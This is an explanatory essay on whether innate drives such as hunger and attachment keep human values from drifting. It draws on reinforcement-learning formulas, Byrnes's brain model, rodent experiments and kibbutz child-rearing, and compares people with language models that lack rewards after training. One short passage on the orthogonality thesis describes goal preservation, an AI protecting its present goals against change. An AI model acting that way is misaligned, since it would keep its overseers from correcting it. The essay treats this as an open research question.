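# Do innate biological drives limit how far human values drift, and what follows for AI systems that lack them?

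## What are innate drives, and what would it mean for them to anchor values?

Innate drives, such as hunger and pain, are sources of reward and aversion that genes largely specify. They are active while people form their values and remain active for life. Biologists and philosophers have long argued over whether these drives keep human values within bounds. The debate now extends to AI, because developers train today's chatbots partly with rewards and then deploy them without any.

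A student might read her way into the view that comfort is contemptible. She turns off the heating, sleeps on the floor and eats one plain meal a day, which leaves her cold every night and hungry every afternoon. By the end of the winter, although nobody has refuted her, she has turned the heating back on and begun to think that the ascetics overstated their case.

Hunger is an innate drive. Innate rewards are the pleasant or unpleasant signals that a drive produces at a given moment, such as her hunger pangs at four in the afternoon and the pleasure of the soup that ends them. Her contempt for comfort was a learned value, which is something a person or machine has come to want or approve of through experience, teaching or thought. She reached it by reflection, meaning that she thought about her own values and was prepared to revise them. Value drift is a gradual change in values that adds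 up over time without anyone having chosen the end point. Her return to the radiator looks more like drift than reflection, since she never decided in October to become more moderate by March.

It matters whether her values changed or only her conduct. She might have turned the heating on and gone on despising both comfort and herself, as plenty of people do. Or she might have got used to the cold. Hunger and cold affect conduct fairly directly. It is harder to establish whether they also change what someone approves of, and it is easy to present evidence about conduct as evidence about approval.

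### Learning from reward

Most of the theory in this area borrows its terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science about systems that learn from reward. A reward function is the rule that assigns a number to what happens. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, give the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess at a superhuman level. Its reward function only checks for checkmate and returns +1 to the winner and −1 to the loser, with no terms for guarding the king or keeping the queen.

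A reward that arrives only at the end of the game gives little help in choosing the twelfth move, so such a program also uses value estimates, which are numbers for how good a position or an option is. The algorithm corrects these estimates as rewards arrive. If positions of a certain kind keep ending in defeat, their estimates fall. The policy is the system's rule for choosing what to do in a given situation, and it tends to pick options with high estimates. The estimates and the policy contain everything a spectator would call skill at chess.

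Learning changes the estimates and the policy but not the reward function. Reward therefore provides a fixed standard for correcting mistaken estimates, which is why the idea of an anchor is plausible. This correction requires rewards to keep coming and the algorithm to keep updating. If updating stops, the estimates stay as they were, right or wrong. If updating continues but every reward is zero, the estimates fall towards zero. "Taking the reward away" can mean either of these cases.

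A value estimate is a number in an algorithm, whereas a learned value is something a person endorses, so treating them as the same thing would be a large assumption. The student presumably had a high estimate for a warm bed all along, even during the few months when she did not endorse it.

### A learning part and a steering part

If people learn from reward, something in them has to act as the reward function. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, proposes where it is in *Two subsystems* (2026), part of an online series on brain-like AI. He divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part, and places the reward function in the steering part. The learning part takes up more than 90 per cent of the brain and includes the cortex, the striatum (a deeper structure that helps to select actions), the hippocampus, the amygdala and the cerebellum. Its output is useless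 early in life and becomes useful through experience. The steering part consists of the hypothalamus and the brainstem. Its circuits come from the genome, and Byrnes compares them to tax software, which handles a long list of special requirements one by one.

Byrnes's account of hunger shows how the two parts work together. When the body runs short of food, the steering part produces the sensation of hunger, starts rewarding the cortex for getting food, reduces fertility and growth, and dulls pain, while the learning part works out where the food is. Animals with similar learning parts can behave differently because their steering parts differ. Byrnes suggests, in what he admits is an oversimplification, that the human brainstem rewards high social status, while a squirrel's rewards burying nuts in the fall.

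The learning and steering parts together produce goals such as getting out of debt. The steering part has no representation of debt or popularity, so it needs some other way to react to something as abstract as a philosophical opinion. Byrnes proposes, as an essay in the magazine *Asterisk* explains, that circuits in the learning part called Thought Assessors learn to predict what the steering part is about to do. Once they have learned to associate an abstract situation with an innate reaction, thinking about the situation can help trigger that reaction. The essay's example is a blunder in front of an admired colleague. In this way, people could come to feel shame about things they did not specifically evolve to be ashamed of.

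Byrnes goes further, tracing every human desire, including compassion and the desire for justice, directly or indirectly to the steering part. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* gives several reasons. One is that MuZero, a game-playing program that learns from reward, would make random moves forever if its reward function always returned zero. Another is that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that orchestrate parenting and sociability, just as others orchestrate aggression. The MuZero argument is good, but it shows only that a learner of that type needs some reward to acquire any aims. A person could acquire her sense of justice through childhood rewards and keep it long after those rewards stopped.

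If Byrnes is right about where desires come from, the student's asceticism also drew on innate reward, perhaps the pleasure of picturing herself as someone her heroes would respect. In that case, her innate drives were in conflict that winter. Her aversion to cold and hunger happened to be stronger, but in another student the wish for respect might have been.

This synthesis is contested. Even the sympathetic *Asterisk* essay calls the theory "far from validated in its details". Byrnes acknowledges opposition from evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who think the mind comes with many specialised innate modules, and from researchers who describe evolution as having pretrained the cortex. If the cortex has innate content, genes could restrict the values people develop, through built-in ways of thinking as well as through reward. Some of that restriction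 might remain even if the rewards stopped.

A review by Chen and Macosko, which has not been peer reviewed, offers some anatomical support. In recent cell atlases of the whole mouse brain, the cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but the hypothalamus, brainstem and other deep regions have the greatest variety of neuron types. Chen and Macosko interpret this as evidence of a general learning machine, built from many copies of a few units, alongside a collection of special-purpose circuits. The pattern fits that interpretation, but many of those circuits run reflexes (swallowing alone coordinates dozens of muscles), and a region full of reflex circuits would show the same variety whether or not it also contributed to people's sense of justice.

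Innate drives persist, but their relative strength changes with puberty, body fat and dominance, which complicates the idea that they anchor values. A sixteen-year-old, for example, finds noticeably different things rewarding than a ten-year-old does.

### Three meanings of "anchor"

People who say that drives anchor human values can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

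They may mean that drives pull values back after they have moved. This is the natural way to read the student's winter, since argument changed her values and discomfort then reversed most of the change. This pull lasts only as long as the drive does, so on this view someone who stopped feeling cold and hunger in November would probably still be an ascetic in March.

The claim that innate drives anchor values may mean that drives limit which values anyone can hold. Perhaps no one can sincerely value a life of unrelieved agony for its own sake, whatever the arguments. Within those limits, though, nothing draws a person towards any particular values. Her values can drift to the limit and stay there for decades.

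Or they may mean only that drives slow the movement. Discomfort makes every step towards asceticism harder, so a change that might have taken a year takes a generation. But the drives don't bring values back or limit how far they can eventually move.

A toy model shows the difference between slowing drift and limiting it. In the model, a value is a point on a line that takes random steps of equal size, left or right. After 100 steps it is typically about 10 steps from where it began, and after 10,000 steps about 100. Halving the step length cuts the second distance to about 50 of the original steps, but the distance keeps growing. If the steps stay full length but some influence undoes a tenth of the accumulated displacement each time, the typical distance levels off at a little over 2 steps. With walls instead of a pull, the point wanders freely until it meets one. Human values are not points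 on a line and people do not revise them at random, but an influence that only slows their drift still just postpones it, so "anchor" is the wrong word for it. Within a single lifetime, though, a slow drift and a weak pull can look much alike.

Whether drives make values stable depends on what "stable" means. It could mean that values stay close to what the drives reward, or that they stay close to what the person endorses after thinking about it. The student had thought about comfort and reached a conclusion, but hunger led her to abandon it. Judged by her October values, the drive made her values less stable.

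### Wilson's leash

The best-known early statement of the idea comes from the Harvard entomologist Edward O. Wilson, who wrote in *On Human Nature* (1978) that "the genes hold culture on a leash". He allowed that the leash was very long, but said that values would inevitably be constrained by their effects on the human gene pool. In a lecture the following year, *Comparative Social Theory*, Wilson (1979) described the leash as short and tight for eating, basic facial expressions and the predisposition towards sexual behaviour, and very long for dress, religious ritual and art.

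This is a claim about limits on populations, and the mechanism Wilson proposes is natural selection. Suppose that a movement persuades nearly everyone to be celibate. People who are by nature hard to persuade will have most of the children, and whatever genetic tendency made them resist will spread. This process doesn't change the minds of those already convinced, who may stay convinced until they die. It is also slow. Wilson estimates that one gene can largely replace another in as few as ten generations, or two to three hundred years, while complex new patterns of behaviour need perhaps hundreds or thousands of generations. So the leash, as he describes it, restricts which values can prevail for long in a population. We can infer little from it about which values one person can hold, and even less about whether her values will return after they change.

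The same lecture does describe something closer to a pull within a lifetime. Wilson writes that long-term defections from the brain's "innate censors and motivators" can only end in dissatisfaction and eventually social instability. For instance, he expects loyalty to family to keep eroding egalitarian communes. He asserts this more than he argues for it. He also raises a more interesting dilemma about reflection, which is that people must choose their future values from among their innate motivators, using guides that are themselves innate motivators. If he is right, the drives always influence reflection, and an opinion against comfort can resist one drive only with the help of another.

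Critics of the leash metaphor have mostly disputed how tightly genes constrain culture. Prosocial World's *a socio cultural anthropologist makes dual inheritance theory come to life* recounts that Peter Richerson, who studies cultural evolution, likes to reply that culture is a pretty big dog on the other end of the leash. The philosopher Holmes Rolston, in *Genes and the Adapted Mind*, argues that selection would have favoured teachability above all, since a person born to fit one culture would struggle when that culture changed. People can become Platonists without having Plato's genes. Rolston does grant that people come with dispositions to fear snakes, seek mates and protect their children. Davis (1980), in *The Importance of Human Individuality for Sociobiology*, takes a middle position, arguing that the brain contains a prewired general foundation for ethical judgment and that societies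 settle the details. He adds that the underlying drives vary widely in intensity from one person to another, so any limit they impose would also vary somewhat.

These objections show that Wilson claimed very little, rather than that he was wrong. A leash long enough to allow every religion on record rules out very little in religion. For the metaphor to be informative, someone has to specify, value by value, what the leash rules out.

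### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights that turn text into a prediction of what comes next. Developers start with random weights, have the network predict each next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text, and adjust the weights slightly to make the right prediction more likely. No one has to score the predictions, because the text supplies the answer. The resulting network can continue a sermon or a swindler's letter equally well. Developers then train it further, partly on examples of good answers and partly with reward. For reward, the model writes a reply, which is scored by a human rater, a second network trained to predict what raters prefer, or an automatic check such as whether code passes its tests. The weights are then adjusted to make high-scoring replies more common. Much of what users notice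 as a chatbot's character, including what it refuses to do, comes from this further training, although Byrnes holds that the capabilities of these models come overwhelmingly from imitation.

The company then releases the model with fixed weights, which don't change while the system is in use. If a user thanks the model or swears at it, those words join the text the model is working from and may well change its next reply, but the weights stay the same and the next user gets the same network. According to *Asterisk*, the store of knowledge in current systems is fixed once training ends, and none of them can learn in a fully continuous way. Developers may collect conversations and use them to train a later version, and some systems keep notes that they can read back, but in ordinary use nothing corresponds to the student's four o'clock hunger. The student has standing reward, which keeps arriving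 and changing the learner for as long as the learner operates, whereas the model had training-only reward, which shapes a system during training and is absent once it is in use.

The comparison also shows a gap in the argument from MuZero. A model trained only to predict text has had no reward function, yet it can produce a passable defence of justice. Byrnes replies that this kind of imitation is unlike anything in biology and that we can't extrapolate from it to systems that learn by reward. He may be right, but then we also can't simply infer what a language model must be missing from what drives do for people.

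### Why the difference bears on final goals

A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, not as a means to something else. In a passage quoted in *Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016), the philosopher Nick Bostrom holds that any level of intelligence could be combined with any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, and it leaves open whether a highly intelligent agent would keep the goal it started with. Some people think such an agent would examine its goals and drop any it found arbitrary or silly. Others expect goal preservation, meaning that the agent would protect its present goals because losing them would make them less likely to be achieved.

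Both views tend to rely on evidence from human beings, the only reflective agents whose whole lives anyone has been able to follow. People convert, lose their faith and change sides, which suggests that intelligence does revise final goals. They also mostly go on wanting food, company and respect through all these changes, which suggests that it does not. But no one has ever watched a person reflect for a lifetime with all the innate rewards switched off. If drives keep human reflection from going to extremes, the moderation of human values is poor evidence about a system without drives. Human fickleness is also poor evidence that such a system would change its mind if drives are what unsettle considered values, as they did the student's.

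Sarma and Hay informally divide human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several millennia of social and cultural history. They imagine an AI system that starts with a core of mammalian goals and gradually learns the finer points of human values from all digitised human literature and film. Developers train language models on human writing too, but without the mammalian core. In its place they use reward-based training, which ends before the model goes into use.

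## How can innate reward pull learned values back?

The simplest rule by which a learner can correct a value estimate as rewards arrive is

V ← V + α(r − V)

where V is the estimate and r is the reward from the latest episode. The difference r − V is the prediction error, or how much better or worse things went than the learner expected. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error the learner corrects each time. The arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old V. If r comes from an innate drive, the rule describes one way for drives to pull values back.

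Suppose a book has persuaded someone that hardship is good, and her estimate of its value, V, starts at +5 on an arbitrary scale. Each cold night she lives through gives her an innate reward of −2. If α is 0.1, she corrects a tenth of the error each night. On the first night the error is −7, so V falls to 4.3. On the second night the error is −6.3, so V falls to 3.67. After n nights V equals −2 + 7 × 0.9ⁿ, which is about 0.4 after 10 nights and about −1.1 after 20. V turns negative on the twelfth night and then gradually approaches −2.

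A stronger conviction lasts longer, but not proportionally longer, because larger errors produce larger corrections. If she had started at +50 instead of +5, V would have turned negative on the thirty-first night.

This is the same kind of pull as in the earlier toy model, where some influence undid a tenth of the displacement at each step. But "back" is slightly misleading, because the rule moves V towards the reward, wherever V was before the book. If she had been fairly indifferent to hardship before the book, at −0.5 say, she would end up disliking it more than she ever had.

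### What the formula leaves out

The formula updates an estimate only when the person has the experience. Someone who praises hardship but lives comfortably never receives the −2, so her estimate can stay at +5 for decades. People sometimes avoid an experience on purpose. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes writes that he has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to get addicted, and he calls this sort of policy "deliberate incomplete exploration". An ascetic could turn down every invitation to a good dinner for the same reason.

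A night of hardship also brings more than one reward. If the cold gives −2 and picturing her heroes' admiration gives +4, the total is +2 and V settles there. Byrnes proposes that the second reward is innate and calls it approval reward. Arguments may keep raising V too. If a meeting of fellow ascetics adds 0.5 to V after each cold night, V levels off at +3, where each night lowers it by the same 0.5. The formula also assumes that she attributes her misery to hardship, but she might attribute it to her thin blanket instead.

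A value estimate also differs from a learned value. A V of −1.1 would make her reluctant to sleep on the floor, but she could regard that reluctance as weakness. Byrnes thinks the two are closer than this suggests. On his account, one algorithm updates desires by changing a person's visceral reactions, the snap sense that something is good or bad, while a separate algorithm learns facts. Learning that Kampala is the capital of Uganda doesn't change a person's desires, but finding a new activity very pleasant creates a desire to do it again, and depression can take away the desire for things a person used to enjoy. So after 20 nights, the idea of hardship would feel worse to her than it did in October. That would presumably make it harder for her to keep approving of hardship, though many people approve of things they dread.

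### Learning that continues and learning that sticks

Innate reward can pull adults' values back only if α stays above zero after childhood. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Byrnes contrasts two accounts. In the first, people keep learning from reward all their lives. A child settles into the patterns of thought and behaviour that her innate rewards favour around her parents, then into others among her friends, and then into others as an adult in society. In the second, which he calls "learn-then-get-stuck", she acquires her patterns in childhood and keeps them whatever rewards come later.

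Byrnes thinks the first account is mostly right, at least for humans. He points out that genes predict adult personality fairly well, while differences in parenting, short of abuse or neglect, predict little. As he recalls the research, parents can influence what a child believes and does, but the influence fades when she grows up. Whole populations of adults also change their habits and opinions. He writes that nearly everyone in the United States once opposed gay marriage and almost nobody does now, which exaggerates a real change. The same adult can also have quite different personalities with family and with friends.

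He explains the fading influence of parents by "shaking the jar". Over a long life people move, change jobs, fall in love and meet strangers, so they try many ways of thinking and behaving, at least a little. They tend to keep the ones that feel natural to them, including some that their upbringing had hidden or made unappealing. Since innate rewards differ between people, and the differences are partly heritable, people settle on different ways. In the formula's terms, a cold night might give one student a reward of −2 and another −0.5, and no amount of shared teaching would keep their estimates together for long.

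Parents also struggle to compete with innate reward. A child who enjoys defiant thoughts is rewarded the moment she thinks them, perhaps 3,000 times a day in Byrnes's made-up comparison. Her parents can't see those thoughts. They praise her a few times a day, sometimes when she has misbehaved without getting caught, and she may not even find the praise rewarding.

His reasons count against the view that adults stop learning, but they are weaker evidence that innate reward shapes what adults learn. If his opponents are right that the cortex has innate content, that content could explain the heritability just as well. And Americans' opinions of gay marriage reversed while their drives presumably stayed much the same. This shows that adult values can change, but not that drives pull them in a particular direction.

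A commenter on the post raises another difficulty. The range of possible lives is so large that a person may need more than a lifetime to get from one part of it to another, even if nothing stops them. Early experience could then fix much about a person, such as their sense of identity, even if α never falls to zero.

Byrnes allows for exceptions. Regional accents from childhood tend to persist, and childhood phobias sometimes do. Accents seem to persist because α has dropped close to zero for one kind of learning. With a phobia, learning may continue but change nothing, because the person takes the fear itself as evidence of danger.

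Byrnes explains the phobia with the Thought Assessors, whose predictions can help cause the reactions they predict. When someone with a phobia sees a garden spider, her brain predicts alarm, the prediction sets off the alarm, and the alarm appears to confirm the prediction. Nothing in her brain registers that the spider was harmless. The writer Scott Alexander calls these self-confirming expectations "trapped priors", and Byrnes notes that thousands of harmless encounters may not change one without carefully designed exposure therapy.

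In the formula, if the reaction equals the prediction, then r = V, so the error is zero and V never changes. If the reaction is 90 per cent prediction and 10 per cent harmless reality (which would be worth 0), then r = 0.9V, and with α at 0.1 each encounter removes only 1 per cent of the fear. Halving the fear then takes about 69 encounters, compared with about 7 if the reaction reflected only the harmless reality. In a case like this, innate reactions keep a learned value in place even though experience does not support it.

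### Reward that depends on the body

Bodily state changes how rewarding things are, but the hardship example treats reward as a constant. A missed meal feels worse to a starving person than to someone who has just had lunch. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* gives the usual examples: warmth is more rewarding when we are cold, and even seawater, which normally tastes nasty, becomes rewarding when we are short of sodium.

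Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this dependence into a theory of where reward comes from. They picture the body's condition as a point in a space with one dimension for each quantity that the body regulates, such as glucose, temperature or the concentration of the blood. Somewhere in the space lies the set point, the body's ideal condition. Drive is the distance between the current condition and the set point, and the reward from eating, drinking or putting on a coat is the amount by which it reduces that distance:

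r = D(before) − D(after)

For a single quantity, drive can be simplified to the squared distance from the set point. An animal that is 10 units short of food has a drive of 100. One unit of food cuts the deficit to 9 and the drive to 81, so the food is worth 19. At a deficit of 2, the same unit reduces the drive from 4 to 1 and is worth 3. At the set point, it is worth −1 because it pushes the animal one unit too far and raises the drive from 0 to 1.

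An animal's needs compete, so severe hunger can lower the value of water. Adding up the squares of the deficits misses this, because each need is then valued separately. Keramati and Gutkin therefore raise each deficit to a power n, add the results and take the m-th root, with n greater than m and m greater than 1. Taking n = 4 and m = 2 gives the same 19 and 3 as before when food is the only need. But for an animal 2 units short of water, a unit of water is worth 3 if it has no food deficit and less than 0.1 if it is also 10 units short of food.

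The learning part of their theory works much like the formula for V. The animal compares the reward it gets with the reward it expected and corrects its estimate of the action's value. Because it learns, it can act before a need arises. Keramati and Gutkin cite an experiment in which animals received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. The drop in temperature was large on the first day and gradually disappeared by the eighth. On the ninth day the cue came without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. A person might similarly learn to avoid hardship before she suffers from it.

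In simulations, this kind of learning keeps the body within bounds. One simulated animal started 30 units from its set point, with no prior information about which actions were good for it, and could move one unit either way on each trial. In a million trials, it never strayed more than 40 units from the set point. Across 100,000 such animals, the average condition converged on the set point and the spread levelled off, as happens in the toy model when something pulls the wandering point back.

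But in these simulations the state of the body settles down, while the value of any particular thing rises and falls with need. The theory therefore predicts that a person's blood sugar will stay steady while how much they value soup changes. It also implies that a drive exerts little pull once the person has satisfied it, so an argument against comfort should meet the least resistance after a good dinner.

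The theory is also limited as an account of values. Physiologists can measure the set point for body temperature, but it is much less clear what the set point for justice or respect would be, and Keramati and Gutkin don't propose one.

### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

The update formula implies that a value changes only after new experience. *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) reports a case in which a drive changed a value before any new experience.

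Researchers trained 12 rats in a chamber with retractable metal levers. When one lever slid out of the wall, with its own sound, a pulse of water about three times as salty as seawater flowed into the rat's mouth through an implanted tube. The rats gaped in disgust. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever, but they turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

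Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats with drugs that mimic the signals of sodium deficiency, a condition these rats had never been in. The next day they presented the levers without salt or sugar. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it, grasped it, and sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers didn't change, so the drugs hadn't just made them more active. The rats hadn't yet tasted salt while deficient, so they couldn't have learned that it would now be pleasant.

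According to Robinson and Berridge, the rats had learned that the lever signaled a salty taste, and their brains recalculated the value of that taste based on their current condition. Several days later, when their sodium levels had recovered, the lever became partly repulsive again, although the rats hadn't tasted the strong solution since the day of the test.

So a drive can overturn a learned aversion at once, but the reversal largely depends on the need. This fits the idea that the pull lasts only as long as the drive. A change of behaviour under deprivation may therefore be very weak evidence of a lasting change of values. If the student had eaten, she might have been a sincere ascetic again within an hour.

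The experiment is weaker evidence about conviction than it may seem. The rats' aversion to the lever itself came from innate disgust, so one innate reaction was overriding the memory of another. The instant change also may not extend to deliberate choice. Robinson and Berridge contrast their result with earlier studies in which rats newly short of sodium failed to pursue actions that would have earned them salt until they had tasted it again in that state. They suggest that the instant change depends on a distinctive cue, such as the lever. The smell of soup is such a cue. A decision about how to live seems more like the choices in the earlier studies, which rested on remembered values and changed only with new experience.

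### Hunger as a teacher

For hardship to bring −2, some part of the brain has to produce it. A candidate in mice is a group of cells in the hypothalamus called AGRP neurons, which become active when the body runs short of energy. Earlier experiments had shown that switching these cells on makes a well-fed mouse eat within minutes. In *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal* (2015), Betley, Xu and colleagues tested whether the cells' activity is unpleasant and whether mice learn from it.

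In one experiment, well-fed mice ate two flavours of gel that contained no nutrients. While they ate one flavour, a light switched their AGRP neurons on, and they later liked that flavour less than before. In another, Betley and colleagues used a drug to silence the neurons in hungry mice, and the mice came to prefer the flavour they had eaten during the silencing. Hungry mice also spent more time in a chamber where they had experienced the silencing, with no food present. Well-fed mice showed no such preference, presumably because they had no hunger to relieve.

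Another experiment resembled the hardship example. Hungry mice learned to press a lever for food pellets, with each pellet requiring more presses than the last. Betley and colleagues then kept 11 mice hungry and let another 11 eat their fill, using light to activate the well-fed group's AGRP neurons during the sessions. At first both groups pressed about equally hard. But the light stayed on however much the well-fed mice ate, so food no longer brought relief. Over 15 sessions their pressing fell almost to the level of mice without stimulation, while the hungry mice kept pressing. The well-fed mice still ate freely available food under stimulation, so they hadn't come to dislike it. They seem to have learned that the food wasn't worth working for, much as the update formula predicts when an action stops being rewarded.

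The signal was fairly weak, however. Mice didn't learn to press a lever or poke their noses into a hole to turn the neurons off. Stimulating the neurons in a particular place didn't reliably make mice avoid that place, and it didn't counteract their preference for a place where they had received cocaine. If hunger changes preferences in small increments, as these results suggest, a strong competing reward could easily outweigh its effect.

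On a rival account, the same neurons leave behind a lasting signal that makes food more rewarding. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, researchers stimulated the neurons before giving mice food. The mice came to prefer the food that followed the stimulation, and after a single trial they would overeat it. A later review, *Obesity*, calls the question "still controversial" and suggests that the effect may depend on whether food is available.

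Drives can pull values back under either account, but the predictions differ for an ascetic who fasts. If hunger itself is a punishment, she learns to value fasting less each time she goes hungry, even if she never gives in. If hunger mainly makes food more rewarding, she has to eat before she learns much, so a strict fast might protect her convictions better than a lax one.

### Drives inside reflection

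The innate drives described so far work through experience, by making a cold night unpleasant or a lever attractive. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes proposes that they also work through thought. He suggests that when people meet an unfamiliar moral case, they think about it from different angles and repeatedly check their innate reactions until they arrive at a feeling about it. The essay offers no experiment to support this hypothesis.

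Suppose someone asks the student, in October, whether she would want her little sister to live as she does. She has no stored answer, so she pictures her sister shivering on the floor, and the picture feels bad, much as the sight of a real shivering child would. She then pictures her sister grown up, tough and unafraid, which feels better. Her answer depends partly on principle and partly on how these pictures felt. She could reach it in a warm room, without experiencing any hardship that would correct her estimates.

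Byrnes makes a similar point about words such as "flourishing", which he says largely means "good". When people ask whether some strange future would count as human flourishing, they imagine it and see whether it seems good to them. The concept seems to extend smoothly to new cases because people judge each case by their own reactions. If he is right, this would explain how people judge their innate motivators with other innate motivators, as Wilson claims they do. Reflection couldn't move someone's values away from her drives as freely as it seems to, because she would be consulting those drives at every step.

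Thinking about something can trigger an innate reaction even if the person will never encounter it. Byrnes imagines being offered a bubble tea for his spouse if he presses a button that would destroy a planet of happy aliens. The planet is too far away ever to affect him, and nobody would ever know what he had done. He wouldn't press the button, because the thought of the aliens' suffering would be as immediately unpleasant to him as stubbing his toe.

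If people keep learning from reward throughout their lives, they might be expected to learn that betraying absent friends is safe and profitable. To explain why this doesn't happen, Byrnes proposes that the brain learns to recognise a fellow human with the help of innate detectors for faces, voices and touch, and that it updates this learned model only when a person is physically present. At other times the model still responds to thoughts about people, but it doesn't change. If so, this pause in learning helps explain why compassion stays stable.

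One commenter on the essay doubts that innate reactions constrain values so strongly. He argues that for most of history, people lived alongside slaves and saw their suffering daily without objecting. In his view, utilitarian concern for everyone's welfare is a recent product of culture and explicit reasoning, and some people now feel it viscerally because they have absorbed it over time. If so, a person who consults her gut may find values she learned from her culture. Byrnes can reply that people feel these values only because culture attached them to some innate reaction. But he would then concede much of the objection, because a reaction that culture can attach to almost anything wouldn't keep values from drifting.

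An experiment could partly test the hypothesis. Researchers might randomly assign volunteers to skip meals or eat normally, then ask them to judge moral cases about food and deprivation, some familiar and some new. If people consult their drives afresh when they reflect, hunger should shift their verdicts more on new cases than on familiar ones, where they already have an answer. The shift should also persist when volunteers have longer to think, whereas extra time should shrink it if reflection mainly applies principles already learned. The researchers would need to include cases unrelated to food, because hunger also makes people tired and irritable, and a shift caused by mood alone would be little evidence for the hypothesis.

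People born unable to feel pain would provide another test. They grow up with the same moral teaching as everyone else but lack one of the reactions that Byrnes thinks people consult. He should expect them to give ordinary answers to familiar questions about pain but diverge from other people on new ones. If culture mostly determines people's answers, theirs should be ordinary on the new questions too. Such people are rare, though, and many know a lot about injury from experience, so a small difference would be hard to interpret.

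## What is the evidence that drives hold human values in place?

Researchers can inject rats with drugs that mimic a shortage of salt, but they can't raise a community of people without hunger or love for their children to see what they come to believe. The human evidence has to come from situations that researchers didn't design, and some of the best comes from communities that deliberately tried to defy a drive.

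### Children who slept apart from their parents

A kibbutz is an Israeli cooperative community whose members traditionally owned everything in common and shared income equally. The founders wanted to free women from child care, weaken the authority of fathers and raise children suited to communal life, so children lived in a children's house from infancy. Parents saw them in the afternoon and evening, put them to bed there and went home. *"Children of the Dream" Revisited* (Aviezer, Van IJzendoorn and colleagues, 1994) describes how two watchwomen on a weekly rota looked after every child under 12 in the kibbutz overnight, making rounds and listening over intercoms. An earlier survey of 183 societies had found none in which infants slept away from their parents.

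Attachment is the bond that makes infants seek out particular carers and makes parents want their children close. If it is an innate drive, the kibbutz is about as direct a historical test as we have of whether an ideology can override such a drive. The ideology gave way, and by the early 1990s only 3 of 260 kibbutzim still had children sleep communally, away from their parents. Aviezer, Sagi and Van Ijzendoorn (2002), in *Balancing the family and the collective in raising children*, argue that the practice was "predestined to be discontinued" because it went against the attachment needs of most parents and children. But an outcome is easier to see as inevitable in hindsight, and the practice took several generations to end.

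Communal sleeping does seem to have been hard on babies. Sagi, Van IJzendoorn and colleagues (1994), in *Sleeping Out of Home in a Kibbutz Communal Arrangement*, compared 23 infants who slept communally with 25 who slept at home but spent their days in similar infants' houses. They used the Strange Situation, a standard procedure in which the mother twice leaves the infant for three minutes and observers watch how the infant responds when she returns. Infants who soon calm down after her return count as securely attached. Of the home sleepers, 20 (80 per cent) were secure, against 11 (48 per cent) of the communal sleepers. The groups were alike in temperament, quality of daytime care and play with their mothers. But the infants were not randomly assigned, and communal sleeping tended to go with a more traditional kibbutz. The watchwomen also changed every week, and *Attachment Goes to Court*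 stresses that the finding concerns nights with unfamiliar carers. A kibbutz's founders could have addressed that problem by assigning regular night staff.

Infants could not vote to end communal sleeping, so attachment can explain why it ended only if it moved the adults. There is some evidence that it did. Mothers led the campaign for change, and most of the professional caregivers, often mothers themselves, supported it. Unease also appeared before the prosperity that later paid for larger homes. Darr, in *Discontent from Within*, finds hidden dissent in kibbutz children's literature of the 1940s and 1950s, when every kibbutz movement still practised communal sleeping.

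The most obvious rival explanation is economic, and it has two versions. In the first, an economic crisis discredited socialism, which led the kibbutzim to give up communal sleeping. A severe debt crisis hit the kibbutzim in 1985. *Economic Crisis and Disillusionment from Socialism* (Abramitzky, Ben-Porath and colleagues, 2025) shows that members of the worst-hit kibbutzim moved to the right in national elections. The ratio of non-left to left votes there rose by 18 percentage points, and the effect lasted more than two decades.

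But the crisis came too late to explain most of the change. For *The Nature versus Nurture Debate and the Direct Effect of Parental Influence*, Ebenstein, Gould and colleagues (2019) collected closing dates for children's houses from 264 kibbutzim. Nearly 80 per cent of the kibbutz children born in 1975 grew up in a children's house, at least at first. By 1985 the figure had fallen to 25 per cent.

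The second version, about prosperity, is much better. Families need space before they can bring their children home. From the 1970s kibbutzim borrowed heavily, mainly for housing and other facilities, while inflation made the loans easy to repay. The traditional kibbutzim that Sagi and colleagues visited all voted to end communal sleeping within about two years of the visit, and many had delayed chiefly because they lacked the money to enlarge homes. Ebenstein and colleagues found no significant relation between a kibbutz's wealth and when it ended communal sleeping, but this is a poor test because their wealth figures date from 2001, after communal sleeping had ended and after the crisis.

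Prosperity explains when kibbutz members could afford bigger homes, but not why they wanted their children to live there when they could have spent the money on a better dining hall. The shift to family housing sped up in the 1980s, when many kibbutzim took on heavy financial obligations to pay for it, so members presumably wanted it quite badly.

They may have learned to want it from outside ideas. The early educators had used psychoanalysis to justify separate sleeping, arguing that it spared children from conflicts with their parents. After the Second World War, the work of John Bowlby and René Spitz on maternal deprivation became influential, and the practice became less strict. Younger members also identified less with the ideology than the founders had. Aviezer and colleagues add that many women turned to motherhood because the work open to them was frustrating. If so, a wish for standing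 may explain some of what looks like attachment.

Parents' drive to protect their children supported the children's house or worked against it, depending on the circumstances. Early on, it favoured the children's house, which was the only brick building in a settlement where adults lived in tents. In 1991, during the Gulf War, fear that a missile might hit a children's house led 14 per cent of kibbutzim to close theirs.

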